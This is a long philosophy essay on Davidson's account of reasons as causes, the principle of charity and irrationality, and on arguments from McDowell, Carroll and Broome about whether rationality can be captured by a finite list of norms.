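Suppose Ruth relents and walks to the shop on Friday. She wants to buy sealant and to say goodbye to the shopkeeper, who is leaving for the winter. She believes the walk will let her do both, so either desire would make it reasonable. Yet she may have gone only for the sealant. If so, Davidson's explanation is that her desire for sealant caused her to go and her wish to say goodbye did not.

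Many philosophers in 1963, under Wittgenstein's influence, denied that reasons could be causes. They thought that a causal explanation brings an event under a law, and that no law connects people's reasons with their acts. Davidson agreed that a strict law must cover any cause and its effect, but he pointed out that the law may describe them in different terms from those we use to explain the effect. No strict law connects ice on a road with cars skidding, but if this ice caused this skid, a strict law still covers the two under some other description, presumably a physical one. Ruth's desire can likewise cause her walk even if no law mentions desires.

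But a belief and a desire can cause the movement they would rationalise without the agent acting intentionally. In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his hands go slack, though he never chose to let go. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, and Davidson concluded that the attitudes must cause the act "in the right way".

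Davidson doubted that anyone could say what the right way is, and simple proposals fail. We might exclude every causal chain that involves the agent's nervousness, but an actor who needs to tremble on stage may frighten himself on purpose, and his trembling is then intentional. We might require the movement to match the agent's plan, but if the climber plans to let go on the count of three, the thought of it may make his hands go slack exactly on three, and he still hasn't let go intentionally.

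The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* connects Davidson's doubt to his wider theory. A full analysis would list the mental and bodily conditions under which a given belief and desire produce an action. We could derive from that list a strict law connecting states of mind with movements of the body, and Davidson holds that no such laws exist. This explains why he gave up looking for a full analysis, but it gives those who think such laws are possible no reason to do the same.

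Stueber (2019), in *Davidson, Reasons, and Causes*, suggests that Davidson was wrong to focus on the causal chain between a person's reasons and her act. A belief and a desire count as her reasons only because of how they fit with the rest of her mind, so no local feature of that chain could show that they caused the act as reasons. This fits well with the interlinking view, but fitting with the rest of a mind can't be all it takes for a belief and a desire to cause an act as reasons. The climber's thought horrifies him because it fits so well with everything else he knows and cares about.

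### One choice, many explanations

We seldom know in advance what someone believes or wants, and we can't infer it from a single choice. Davidson considers an agent who bets a dollar that the next card will be a club. Suppose the prize is five dollars and he doesn't get his dollar back. If he cares only about money and thinks that one card in four is a club, the bet is worth 0.25 × 5 − 1 dollars to him, a gain of 25 cents. But he may think that clubs are much rarer, say one card in ten, and enjoy gambling enough to pay 75 cents for the fun of it. The bet is then worth 0.1 × 5 − 1 + 0.75 dollars, which is also 25 cents. Or he may be sure that the next card won't be a club, and bet because he wants the dealer, his nephew, to have the dollar.

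We can find out more by making him other offers:

| What he might believe and want | Bets for a $5 prize? | Bets for a $3 prize? | Gives the dealer $1 without a game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One card in four is a club; he wants money | Yes | No | No |
| One card in ten is a club; he wants money and enjoys the game | Yes | Yes | No |
| No club is coming; he wants his nephew to have the dollar | Yes | Yes | Yes |

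If he refuses the smaller prize, only the explanation in the top row fits. But he may also have tired of cards, resented the cut in the prize, or chosen against his own preferences. We learn something from his refusal only if we assume that his attitudes stayed much the same between offers and that he mostly chooses what they favour. Without those assumptions, any behaviour fits any set of attitudes if we suppose he makes enough mistakes.

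The principle of charity supplies the assumption. W. V. Quine, Davidson's teacher, had proposed a version for translators, who should suspect their translation if it makes the speakers assert obvious falsehoods. Davidson's version covers all interpretation, including that of people who share our language. Ludwig, in *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*, divides it into two principles. Coherence requires us to find a person's attitudes and choices largely reasonable in relation to one another. Correspondence requires us to find most of her beliefs true. We relied on both with the gambler when we assumed that his choices made sense together and that he saw the same cards on the table as we did.

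Attitudes also come in large groups. Davidson argues that we can't credit someone with the thought that a piece of ice is melting unless she has many true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold, solid and connected with water. The groups include desires and dispositions to act. A belief that it is about to rain would hardly be that belief if it didn't tend to make someone who wanted to stay dry take an umbrella. This is Davidson's holism about the mind, the thesis that a belief or desire has its content only because of its place among many others.

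Davidson sometimes writes as if charity requires an interpreter to maximise her agreement with the person she is interpreting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with Richard Grandy's weaker rule, that we should minimise errors we can't explain. Grandy's rule is better, because if the station clock has stopped at nine, we should expect a traveller who has just looked at it to be wrong about the time.

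Someone could accept charity as good advice for interpreters but deny that anything about minds follows from it. On this view, a thoroughly irrational person might have definite beliefs that nobody could ever work out. Davidson answers that only a belief's causes in the world and its relations to other attitudes make it the belief it is, so without those relations there is no belief for the interpreter to miss. People who think that a belief is a sentence-like state of the brain, with a content of its own, will reject this. Much of the dispute over whether rationality is a condition of having a mind depends on whether Davidson is right about this.

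### How irrationality is possible

Davidson accepts that people can be irrational, but he restricts the word to failures to meet the agent's own standards. This excludes people who merely strike us as foolish, such as believers in astrology who have weighed what they take to be the evidence.

His best example comes from his own life. One warm afternoon in Princeton he came home to a row of attached houses, walked in through an open door and found his neighbour's wife there. She offered him a drink, which he thought was kind of her because he believed he was in his own house. He noticed that the furniture had moved, as it did when his wife rearranged it, and that much of it was new. He realised he was next door only when he saw that the room was a mirror image of his own.

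Davidson says that he wasn't irrational simply in believing he was at home. He had departed from his own standards by inventing one strange explanation after another without considering a simpler one. If he had asked himself which house he was in, judged that his evidence favoured the neighbour's, and still believed he was at home, he would have broken the principle of total evidence, which tells us to accept the hypothesis best supported by all our available evidence. Davidson takes this principle from Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel. It concerns what the thinker takes her evidence to support, so, like inter-level coherence, it can miss the man with the glass of petrol.

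The principle of continence, the counterpart for action, forbids us to do one thing intentionally when we judge, on all the considerations available to us, that something else we could do would be better. Suppose the man on the tram decides that the danger from the branch doesn't justify the time and trouble of going back, and goes back anyway. According to Davidson, he doesn't yet contradict himself, because his judgement about what is best is conditional on certain considerations, and so is consistent with judging outright that he should return. He is inconsistent only because he also holds that he ought to act on his judgement of what is best, all things considered.

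Davidson thinks the man on the tram knows what he is doing and goes back intentionally. He therefore rejects Socrates' view that the man couldn't knowingly act against his own better judgement. He also rejects the picture suggested by Medea, who begs her own hand not to kill her children, as if someone else were moving it. On Davidson's account, the man's desire to move the branch affects him twice. It gives him a reason to go back, which he judges to be outweighed by the time and trouble. It then causes him to ignore his principle of acting on that judgement, without being a reason to ignore it.

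Davidson finds the same structure in wishful thinking, where one state of mind causes another without being a reason for it. A young man who wishes he had shapely calves comes to believe that he has them. His wish causes the belief but is not evidence for it.

One person's mental state can cause another's without being a reason for it, and without either person being irrational. If I grow a beautiful flower because I want you to come into my garden, my desire may cause you to want a closer look, but it isn't your reason for wanting one. Davidson proposes that a single mind can also have parts that affect one another in this way, each more consistent than the whole. The parts may overlap, and we needn't imagine a little person in each. If a mind can be divided like this, a learner driver called Carlos, who has failed his test twice, can believe both that he will fail again and that he will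 pass. But Davidson thinks Carlos can't put the two beliefs together and knowingly believe the contradiction.

An interpreter can't use this device without limit. The more incoherence she finds in Carlos, the less reason she has to credit him with beliefs about driving tests at all, since she identified those beliefs by how they fit with his other thoughts. And if she explains his lapse by finding good reasons for it, she no longer shows that he was irrational.

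### The thin claim and its critics

Davidson makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The thin claim is that every intentional act has a primary reason. The thick claim is that anyone with attitudes is largely rational. An akratic act has a primary reason, and so does the radio man's trip to fetch a chair, if we count his disposition to turn on radios as a favourable attitude. If Davidson had established only the thin claim, describing an act would show only that the agent saw something in its favour. He needs holism and charity to get from the thin claim to the thick one.

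Rosalind Hursthouse's "Arational Actions" (1991) denies even the thin claim. In one example, a woman scratches out the eyes in a photograph of someone she hates. Other people jump for joy, ruffle the hair of someone they love, or kick a door that won't open. Hursthouse holds that people do these things intentionally, in the grip of an emotion, but not to achieve anything. The woman doesn't believe she is hurting her enemy, and we would make her seem sillier than she is if we attributed that belief to her to complete the explanation.

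Davidson's definition doesn't mention further ends, so a Davidsonian needn't supply one. The woman wants to scratch out those eyes and believes that she is doing so, which satisfies the definition. Ludwig reports a related objection from Don Locke and Alfred Mele, that some people act for the sake of the act itself. He replies that we can still match any act with a conclusion about what it is best to do and what would count as doing it. His reply seems right for someone who goes for a walk because she likes walking, but forced for someone who kicks a door and would say a second later that it was a stupid thing to do.

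The definition therefore fits Hursthouse's cases, but it makes some primary reasons nearly empty. We understand the woman when we learn whose photograph it is and what that person did, not when we are told that she wanted to scratch out the eyes. Someone who holds the interlinking view will take this as a sign that acts can make sense in light of a relationship without being a means to anything. A Davidsonian could count the hatred itself as the favourable attitude, but would then need to explain how hating someone makes it reasonable to damage their picture.

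Kieran Setiya's doubts concern a stronger version of the thin claim, known as the guise of the good, which holds that people always act because they see something good in what they do. Davidson comes close to this when he requires the contents of a person's reasons to imply that there is something valuable or desirable about the act. Asarnow (2021), in *Action and Rationalization*, draws an argument from Setiya's work and agrees with him that not every act is partly caused by a belief that it is good. For example, a man can pick at a scab without thinking that any good will come of it.

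Setiya also denies that reasons must make an act even roughly rational. He cites Thomas Nagel's example of a man whose thirst drives him to put a coin in a pencil sharpener. If the man thinks the sharpener sells drinks, he has an ordinary primary reason and a very odd belief. If he has no such belief, we can't see what the coin is for. Setiya still counts the act as intentional, because the man doesn't do it by reflex or by accident. We might then wonder why a theory of action should require an act to be rationalised, rather than just to have the right kind of cause.

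Asarnow answers with the example of a woman who walks to the library on an icy day. She goes there to borrow a book, and she keeps to the sunny side of the street to avoid the ice. If she is on the sunny side the whole way, walking to the library and walking on the sunny side are one event, and both desires helped to cause it. But she didn't go to the library to avoid the ice. Causation holds between events however we describe them, so it can't match each desire with the right description of the walk. It also can't explain why the man at the switch intentionally lit the room but didn't intentionally alert the prowler. Asarnow argues that rationalising can do both, because it connects attitudes with acts under particular descriptions.

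This is a good argument for keeping the thin claim modest. The modest version doesn't require the woman to believe that walking is good, and Asarnow wants an account that allows for highly irrational acts. But it doesn't make the man with the mud intelligible, because even he has a primary reason for going to the river. The man with the pencil sharpener doesn't undermine the thick claim, as long as he is sane enough about other things for us to know that he is thirsty and holding a coin.

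### How rational must a mind be?

Psychologists have produced evidence that might seem to refute the thick claim. In one well-known experiment, the selection task, people see four cards that show E, C, 5 and 4. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants have to turn over as few cards as possible to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The correct answer is E and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule, but many people choose E and 5.

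Ludwig replies that the psychologists could identify this mistake only by assuming that the participants understood the instructions, wanted to solve the problem and turned over the cards they meant to. He adds that people often hear "if" as "if and only if", which would make the 5 worth checking, and that they see their error once someone explains it. The results do show that the thick claim can't require people to follow every valid rule of inference, but that requirement would make it a poor claim anyway.

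Christopher Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1986) argues for a much weaker condition on philosophical grounds. Nobody could keep all her beliefs consistent. A truth table for 138 logically independent beliefs has 2¹³⁸ lines. Cherniak calculated that a computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton could not finish in twenty billion years, and people have far more than 138 beliefs. He concluded that an agent has to draw some of the useful inferences open to her and remove some of her inconsistencies, but that no particular inference is compulsory.

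To support this last point, Cherniak asks us to imagine people who find easy the inferences we find hard, and the reverse. They might see at a glance that a difficult theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but struggle to infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and wet". Stephen Stich, in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), uses the same idea to deny that all thinkers must share a fixed stock of true and rational beliefs.

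Ludwig replies that nothing in the story makes these people massively inconsistent, so they may still be largely rational. He adds that the story may not make sense, because someone who can't see that "it is cold" follows from "it is cold and wet" doesn't seem to have the concept of "and". Her supposed theorems would then not be about what we take them to be about. This is convincing for "and", but much less so for an inference such as the one to the card marked 4, which plenty of people who understand "if" fail to make. So at most a few very simple inferences are compulsory for anyone who has the concepts involved.

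Davidson can accept nearly all of this. He says that nothing settles in advance which departures from rationality we will be able to understand, and because he divides the mind into parts, he must already tolerate a good deal of inconsistency between them. But on this reading, the thick claim no longer requires anyone to satisfy each norm on a list, so two people with rather different failings could both have minds.

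### Does Davidson support a list?

Davidson goes further than most defenders of the list in one respect, since he thinks nobody is in a position to opt out of its basic principles. He imagines a tenant who prefers a large house at $1,000 a month to a medium one at $800, and the medium one to a small one at $600, because each step up costs only a little more. But the tenant prefers the small house to the large one, because a $400 difference is too big. Davidson objects that whichever house the tenant takes, there is another he would rather have. The tenant replies that these are Davidson's standards and not his. Davidson's considered view is that he should never have asked the tenant to agree, because everyone with attitudes already conforms, for the most part, to the basic principles of logic and decision theory, the requirement of total evidence and the principle of continence.

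His theory of interpretation shows why he thinks so. Following the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, Davidson gives a desirability of 0 to anything that is true as a matter of logic, because nobody has anything to gain from its being true. We can then calculate how likely a person thinks s is from how much she wants s to be true and how much she wants it to be false:

prob(s) = 1 / (1 − des(s)/des(not-s))

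If a fair wind on the day of the crossing has a desirability of 3 for Ruth, and its absence has −1, her credence in a fair wind is 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. If she instead gave the wind 3 and its absence 1, preferring each to a logical truth, the same calculation would give 1/(1 − 3), or −0.5, which can't be a credence because credences can't be negative. An interpreter who got this result would have to conclude that she had misread Ruth's preferences or that Ruth had no such credence. Davidson also argues that someone who knew only which sentences a speaker would rather have true could work out which expression in her language meant "not both", because no other meaning would fit the pattern of preferences.

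This supports the loose form of the agency claim, that a mind needs a fair measure of coherence. It doesn't support the identity claim. Even if nobody could have credences without roughly obeying the rules of probability, being rational might consist in much more than obeying them.

After naming his principles, Davidson warns that he has made it seem as if there were a short and definite set of them, and adds, "There is no such list." We understand one person's oddities against the background of her sanity in other matters, and someone else's against a different background. The norms might still be the same for everyone, as two students can pass the same exam by answering different questions. But then somebody would have to specify the norms in advance, and Davidson thinks nobody can.

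A defender of the list can accept Davidson's further claim that there are no strict laws of psychology without giving anything up, though the claim seems to count against a list. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* reports his example of the truism that a man who wants to eat an acorn omelette generally will, if he has the opportunity and no other desire overrides. We can tell beforehand whether the conditions of a law about falling bodies hold, and what to allow for if they don't, but we may find out that another desire was stronger only when the man eats something else. This is a difficulty about predicting what people will do. A norm against contradictory intentions could be strict even if we had no law for predicting who would break it.

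The tenant is a harder case for her. He can answer the charge that his preferences form a cycle. With all three houses available he would take the large one, and he prefers the small to the large only when there is no medium one. If "the small house when the medium one is available" and "the small house when it isn't" are different options for him, he has no cycle. Davidson admits that he might have trouble explaining why it is irrational to let the medium house make this difference. The ban on cycles doesn't specify how finely to divide the options, so an interpreter must decide which differences between them it makes sense for the tenant to care about before applying it. On Davidson's account, we find out what the tenant's attitudes are by looking for the ones that make the best sense of him, so a defender can't reply that finding them out is a separate job and that the norm applies only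 once it is done.

None of this amounts to the interlinking view. Davidson's holism connects attitudes by their contents, such as a belief about ice with beliefs about cold and water, and a person could have all of those connections even if nothing she did from day to day was part of anything larger. His explanations of action come closer, since the man gets off the tram because of the hedge, and goes to the hedge because of the people who use the path. But Davidson needs only beliefs and desires to explain this, not anything as large as a project or a friendship.

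Davidson's principles can also conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people with limited time can't check their logic, gather all their evidence and weigh every relevant consideration before they act, so they must decide which to neglect. If the principles had a fixed order of priority, a longer list could include it. Davidson never says whether they do. His remarks about decision theory suggest that ideally the principles wouldn't conflict, and his denial that there is a list suggests that nobody could rank them. John McDowell has a different reason for denying that any set of rules could capture what rationality requires. He thinks rationality is an ideal, and that our present understanding of it may always need correcting.

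## Whether rationality can be written down as rules

McDowell and others say that rationality is not codifiable, meaning that no set of rules captures it. Rationality would be codifiable if we could state a complete set of general rules and apply them mechanically to every case, without further judgement. The list view requires a complete set of norms, but not a mechanical way to apply them. An argument against codifiability could therefore succeed without refuting the list view.

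### Correcting our idea of what is rational

We can understand an event by seeing that such things regularly happen, as natural scientists do. We understand people differently, according to McDowell (1998), in *The Constitutive Ideal of Rationality*, because we see what someone does as part of the life of an agent who can shape her thought and action in the light of an ideal. His argument that nobody can write this ideal down comes from an earlier paper, "Functionalism and Anomalous Monism" (1985). Both the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Brink (2012), in *The Role of Normativity and Rationality in Establishing Mental Anomalism*, discuss it at length. It runs roughly like this:

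1. To make sense of someone is to find that what she thinks and does is, at least approximately, as it rationally ought to be.
2. Sometimes we can do this only by correcting our conception of what rationality requires.
3. However often we have corrected our conception, it still falls short of the ideal, in ways that we can't anticipate.
4. So no list of norms that anyone could state captures what rationality requires.

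Makinson's author, who says in his preface that his book contains mistakes, may force us to correct our view of rationality. If we conclude that he is rational although he knows that his beliefs can't all be true, we have changed that view rather than our view of him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that McDowell overlooks a simpler explanation of most such cases. When we struggle to understand someone and then succeed, we have usually learned something new about her or her surroundings. Suppose a neighbour drives to work by a road that takes twenty minutes longer. His choice looks senseless until we hear that his brother died on the shorter road. We always thought that grief could be a reason to avoid a place, so our standards haven't changed.

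Sometimes we don't even need new information. After a morning with a guide in a Kenyan game park, Davidson remarked to his companion that the guide had an oddly high voice, that Helen was a surprising name for a man, and that it was strange for the uniform to include a skirt. His companion had to point out that the guide was a woman. This explained everything that had puzzled him without teaching him anything about what it is reasonable to wear.

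These cases show that we can't support the second premise just by pointing out that people are hard to understand. But they don't explain away the case of Makinson's author, because we knew everything relevant about him from the start.

The third premise is the weakest. McDowell writes that "there is sure to be a gap" between anyone's present conception and the ideal, and that only a complacent person would forget it. But past corrections show only that we may need to make more. Lavoisier's 1789 list of the chemical elements included light and heat. Chemists have corrected it many times since, and nobody infers that the elements can't be listed. A correction can also replace one general norm with another, as Easwaran's did when he made room for Makinson's author. McDowell also insists in the 1998 paper that making sense of people is a way of finding out how things are. If so, there is something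 to find out, and it might turn out to be a list.

McDowell's premise is more plausible if rationality includes wanting the right things, as he thinks it does. People keep finding new things worth caring about, and it is hard to imagine a final list of them. But someone who defends only a list of coherence norms isn't trying to list what is worth caring about.

McDowell also wanted his argument to explain why Davidson denies that strict laws connect states of mind with states of the body. The Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that it fits Davidson's views. Davidson holds that an interpreter can find out what people think only because they mostly think as they ought to. He recognises that we occasionally lapse from our standards. McDowell adds a gap between our standards and the correct ones, and nothing in his discussion guarantees that anybody ever thinks as the correct ones require. *Belief,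 Rationality and Psychophysical Laws* makes the related complaint that Davidson's own argument depends on blurring two ways of understanding the "constitutive ideal of rationality".

McDowell could reply that someone who avoids obvious contradictions and usually follows her evidence may already be close to the ideal, even if the ideal differs from her conception of it in ways nobody has thought of. But he would need a reason to think that future corrections will leave these basic standards in place, and once he had one, it would be tempting to write those standards down.

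If rationality is uncodifiable, no exceptionless rule determines what a person with certain beliefs ought to conclude. There could still be an exceptionless law about what she will conclude, given those beliefs and the state of her brain. Such a law might predict that after forty hours without sleep she will make a particular mistake in adding up a bill. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia calls McDowell's uncodifiability a red herring in the debate about laws of behaviour. This seems right, but it doesn't help the list view, which concerns what people ought to think.

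### Rules with exceptions

It isn't clear whether McDowell also thinks that the rules of rationality have exceptions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, this claim neither implies nor follows from the claim that our grasp of the rules can change. For example, our grasp of the closure norm has changed as philosophers have had to narrow it, but one of the narrower versions may have no exceptions. Conversely, we might never have any reason to revise Quine's principle of conservation, even though it allows for exceptions. It requires us to change as few beliefs as possible when something surprises us, but only "other things being equal."

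William Child argued in 1993 that the rules of rationality have exceptions. To understand one another we rely on rules of thumb, such as that someone who wants to get home quickly and sees a free taxi will take it. She won't if she is short of money, distrusts the driver, or has just noticed an old friend across the road. Child adds that there are no fixed ends that all human beings pursue, or even that one person pursues all her life. Scientists also don't share a fixed set of values to maximise when they choose between theories, and simplicity may favour one theory while scope favours another. Anyone applying a general rule has to work out the relevant ends and values from the situation, so the rule alone doesn't settle what to do or believe.

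The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that physics is no different. A struck match lights only if it is dry, there is enough oxygen, the wind isn't too strong, and so on. A strict law would have to include all these conditions, but nobody thinks such a law is impossible in principle. In the same way, we could write a person's ends into the rule. Child says that the details are many and varied, but doesn't explain why we could never include them.

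This reply was aimed at Child's conclusion about laws, but it works for some norms too. Means-end coherence already applies to whatever end a person has, so differences in people's ends are no problem for it. It is harder to write a norm for choosing between theories. A norm could require each scientist to follow her own weighting of simplicity and scope, but then someone who gave simplicity no weight would satisfy it. A norm that fixed the weights for everyone would be wrong about some sciences. Child allows that some principles of rationality may be true without exception, so he could accept every norm in the table. He would deny only that they settle everything it is rational to think and do.

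A better explanation of why the rules might have exceptions is that they compete, as Davidson's principles do when someone is short of time. If nothing ranks them, each can hold only when the others don't interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates such conflicts with arguments by Marcia Baron and Alison McIntyre. Baron argues that self-deception is generally wrong, partly because it tends to perpetuate itself, but that a harmless false belief can help someone live with what she can't change or treat other people more generously. It may then be practically rational for her to be irrational in what she believes. McIntyre argues that acting against one's own considered judgement can be more rational than blindly following it, since a person may be mistaken about what she has most reason to do and may have had too little time to think it through.

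McIntyre is careful not to call such acts rational outright. A defender of the list can therefore reply, as he did to Arpaly about Emily, that the more rational act may still fall short of full rationality. We can identify a fully rational person without ranking the norms, because we need only know that she has broken none of them. But if nobody with limited time can satisfy them all, nobody is fully rational, and most of our judgements are about who is more rational than whom. A list without a ranking would often leave those judgements unsettled.

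### Carroll's regress

Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a comic dialogue from 1895, suggests a different reason why a list might never be enough. Achilles has a notebook, in which the Tortoise asks him to write two claims and a conclusion:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

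The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept it. He says that he doesn't yet accept that Z follows from A and B. Achilles asks him to accept this as well, and the notebook fills up:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.
- (D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.
- (E) If A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise readily accepts C, and then D, and each time points out that he still hasn't accepted Z. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing. They have reached a thousand and one steps by the Tortoise's count, with several million to come.

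Peter Winch, a philosopher of social science, drew a general lesson from the story. As Fandom's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* reports, he thought that learning to infer is learning to do something, and that explicit precepts can never sum up a human activity, because we can't reduce applying them properly to following further precepts. Turned against the list view, the argument is this:

1. To satisfy a norm, a person must accept it and work out what it requires of her.
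2. Working this out is a further step, from the norm and her situation to an attitude.
3. If she accepts another norm about how to take that step, she has one more norm to apply and still hasn't taken the step.
4. So being rational can't consist in satisfying a list of norms, however long.

Ruth could be in the Tortoise's position. She might write down the rule "intend whatever you believe you must intend in order to reach your ends", agree with it, and conclude that she ought to intend to buy the sealant. She might then add a second rule, "intend to do what you believe you ought to do", and agree with that too. Even after accepting both rules, she could still have no intention of buying the sealant.

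The first premise is the weakest, because people can satisfy a norm without consulting it. For thousands of years, people who had never heard of the closure norm have satisfied it by drawing the conclusions of simple arguments. The Tortoise violates it once he believes that A and B are true and accepts C, provided he cares whether Z is true. Accepting D and E doesn't help him, and neither would accepting the closure norm itself. He needs to believe that Z is true. Similarly, Ruth needs an intention, and adding more cards can't substitute for it.

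Before he accepts C, the Tortoise lacks the conditional belief, so he doesn't violate the closure norm as stated in the table. He may still seem irrational. A defender of the reduction could add a norm about very simple inferences, or say that someone who accepts A and B but sees no connection between them and Z hasn't understood the word "equal".

Winch could reply that satisfying a norm isn't the same as reasoning. If the Tortoise came to believe Z because a branch fell on his head, he would satisfy the closure norm without inferring anything. That's true, and it's a good reason to want norms about what people base their beliefs on, as Broome does. But the Tortoise could satisfy such a norm by believing Z on the basis of A and B, without accepting the norm itself. The regress returns only if we suppose that basing a belief on others always requires a further belief that they support it,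 and Carroll's story is a good reason not to suppose this.

Carroll's regress doesn't rule out a mechanical procedure either. A machine built to print Z whenever its memory contains A and B can do so without first storing C. If its engineer only added more sentences to its memory and built in no way of acting on them, it would print nothing. So the regress refutes the idea that someone could become rational merely by accepting enough rules. Defenders of the list view don't need that idea, though it is easy to assume when we picture a rational person as someone who carries the list around and consults it.

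### Maurice stays at home

A norm that forbids a pattern of attitudes applies to a person only once we have said what her attitudes are about. John Broome's example of Maurice shows how much can depend on this. Given a choice between visiting Rome and going mountaineering, Maurice prefers Rome, because mountains frighten him. Given a choice between Rome and staying at home, he prefers to stay at home, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he prefers mountaineering, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly.

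Maurice seems to prefer home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering and mountaineering to home. This breaks the rule of transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. Maurice can reply that "home" covers two different options. One is staying at home after turning down Rome, which is merely dull of him, and the other is staying at home after turning down the mountains, which is cowardly. He then has four options, which he ranks as follows, from best to worst:

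1. staying at home after turning down Rome
2. visiting Rome
3. mountaineering
4. staying at home after turning down the mountains

This ranking has no cycle, but it commits Maurice to preferring the first option to the fourth. Nobody can test that preference by offering him the two together, because each option is defined partly by what else was on offer.

Maurice's reply is reasonable, but anyone could give a similar one. Suppose we count an option as different whenever the alternative to it is different. With three places to go, there are then three pairs and six options, and each option appears in only one pair. A cycle needs an option that the person prefers to something in one pair and ranks below something else in another, so no set of choices between pairs could show that someone's preferences are cyclical. Broome pointed out that redescribing options in this way can make requirements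 such as transitivity vacuous, as Filipović reports in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*.

Davidson's tenant used the same device to defend his preferences among the three houses. Broome's argument makes this a general problem for the list:

1. Transitivity forbids a cycle only if each option in it stays the same from one comparison to the next.
2. We can make any apparent cycle disappear by describing the options finely enough.
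3. So transitivity forbids nothing until someone decides which differences make two options distinct.
4. The differences that count are those that justify a preference, and no coherence norm determines which differences those are.
5. So no list consisting only of coherence norms is complete.

Broome uses this argument against moderate followers of Hume, who think that reason can criticise a combination of preferences but never a single preference. If he is right, they can't criticise the combination without first deciding that it would be irrational to prefer staying at home in one of Maurice's situations to staying at home in the other, which is a judgement about a single preference.

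The fourth premise is the weakest, because we might let Maurice decide which differences count. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) defends moderate Humeans in a similar way. It argues that decision theory assumes a description of the agent's problem that already includes everything relevant to the agent, and so does not determine whether that description is legitimate. The theorems that derive a utility function from someone's preferences make the same assumption. If Maurice really minds being a coward, he has four options and no cycle. If he admits that he doesn't care what he turned down, he has three options and cyclical preferences, which transitivity still forbids.

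This is a good reply as long as we have evidence, beyond his choices between these three trips, of what Maurice cares about. For example, he might blush when someone mentions the mountains, or have gone out of his way on other occasions to avoid looking timid. Without such evidence, we could always explain away the cycle in his preferences by supposing that he cares about whatever difference removes it.

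This reply also makes transitivity very easy to satisfy. Suppose Maurice's cousin makes all the same choices with no thought of cowardice, because he sincerely cares whether the alternative to staying at home begins with the letter M. On this reply, his preferences are as coherent as Maurice's. A defender can accept this and treat the cousin like the man who doesn't mind pain on future Tuesdays, whose fault, if he has one, isn't incoherence. But then the ban on cycles can't rule out strange preferences like the cousin's without anyone having to judge what is worth caring about, as some people hoped it would.

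A bolder reply is to add rules to the list for when options count as different. The simplest rule would be never to count options as different merely because the alternatives are different. This would make Maurice's preferences cyclical again, but it would also make ordinary good manners irrational. A guest may refuse the last slice of cake but take one when there are two left. Under this rule, she prefers no cake to a slice and also a slice to no cake.

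We could make exceptions for courage and manners, but then we would have to consider loyalty, gratitude, regret and everything else that might make it matter what a person turned down. But the rule needn't be long. Someone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter could say that two options differ only if one would be more pleasant than the other, which would settle the question for Maurice, his cousin and the guest. Most people would reject this rule, since Maurice might have reason not to be a coward even if he would enjoy the evening just as much. Still, nobody has proved that no better rule of this kind exists, so we can't rule out a finite list that tells us which differences matter.

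But such a rule wouldn't be a coherence norm. To apply it, we would have to know what Maurice would enjoy, or what courage is, and we can't learn either from the form of his preferences. Whether the rule is true would also depend on what is worth caring about. A defender can accept the rule if they think the list may include any general norm, but not if they think being rational consists only in being coherent.

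### A list without a procedure

McDowell's 1985 paper also challenges the philosopher Brian Loar on deductive reasoning. Loar agreed that we can't make sense of people whose attitudes break certain logical constraints, but saw no reason why physical states couldn't mirror those constraints. If one brain state goes with believing both p and q, and another with believing not-p, it may simply be a physical fact that the second doesn't occur when the first does. As Brink explains, McDowell answered that Loar's constraints are only a small part of deductive reason, which includes everything that follows from anything. Loar admitted that his constraints don't require a person to be "even rudimentarily proficient at making inferences". McDowell thought he could come close to proving that no system described in purely physical terms could match the whole of deductive reason, because there is no mechanical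 test for whether an argument is valid.

Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical test can determine, for every argument, whether it is valid, even in the ordinary logic of "and", "not", "if", "all" and "some". A machine can search through all possible proofs, and if an argument is valid, it will eventually find one. If the argument is invalid, the machine may search forever, and no procedure can correctly identify every case in which this will happen.

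Yet Kurt Gödel had already shown that a finite list of axiom schemas and rules of inference is enough to prove every valid argument in this logic. So the logic has a complete list of rules but no mechanical test for validity, and defenders of the list view need that combination to be possible. For example, the norm "do not have beliefs that logically cannot all be true" fits on one line, and a person's beliefs either satisfy it or don't, though no machine could tell us which in every case. Makinson's author is a reason to doubt that the norm is correct, but that is a separate problem. The lack of a test limits people as much as machines, so it doesn't show that people have a grasp of logic that a physical system couldn't have.

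Arithmetic is different, because Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable, provided that a machine could recognise which statements are axioms. This applies to the axioms and induction schema mentioned earlier. Arithmetical truths are definite, yet no such list captures them all. If the requirements of rationality are like this, the list view is false. McDowell's premise that our conception always falls short of the ideal would make it false, but he has no proof of that premise comparable to Gödel's. His argument therefore gives us reason to doubt that any list we have now is final, but not to think that there is no final list.

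Maurice's case is the reverse of the one in logic. Once someone has decided how many options he has, a machine can easily check his preferences for cycles. If he has ten options and a strict preference between every two, it need only check the 120 sets of three, because any longer cycle would contain a cycle of three. The hard part is deciding how many options he has, which a list of coherence norms doesn't settle. Broome's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a finite list of schemas than McDowell's or Carroll's. A defender of the list must either let people's own concerns determine how many options they have, and count Maurice's cousin as perfectly coherent, or find a finite theory of which differences are worth caring about.

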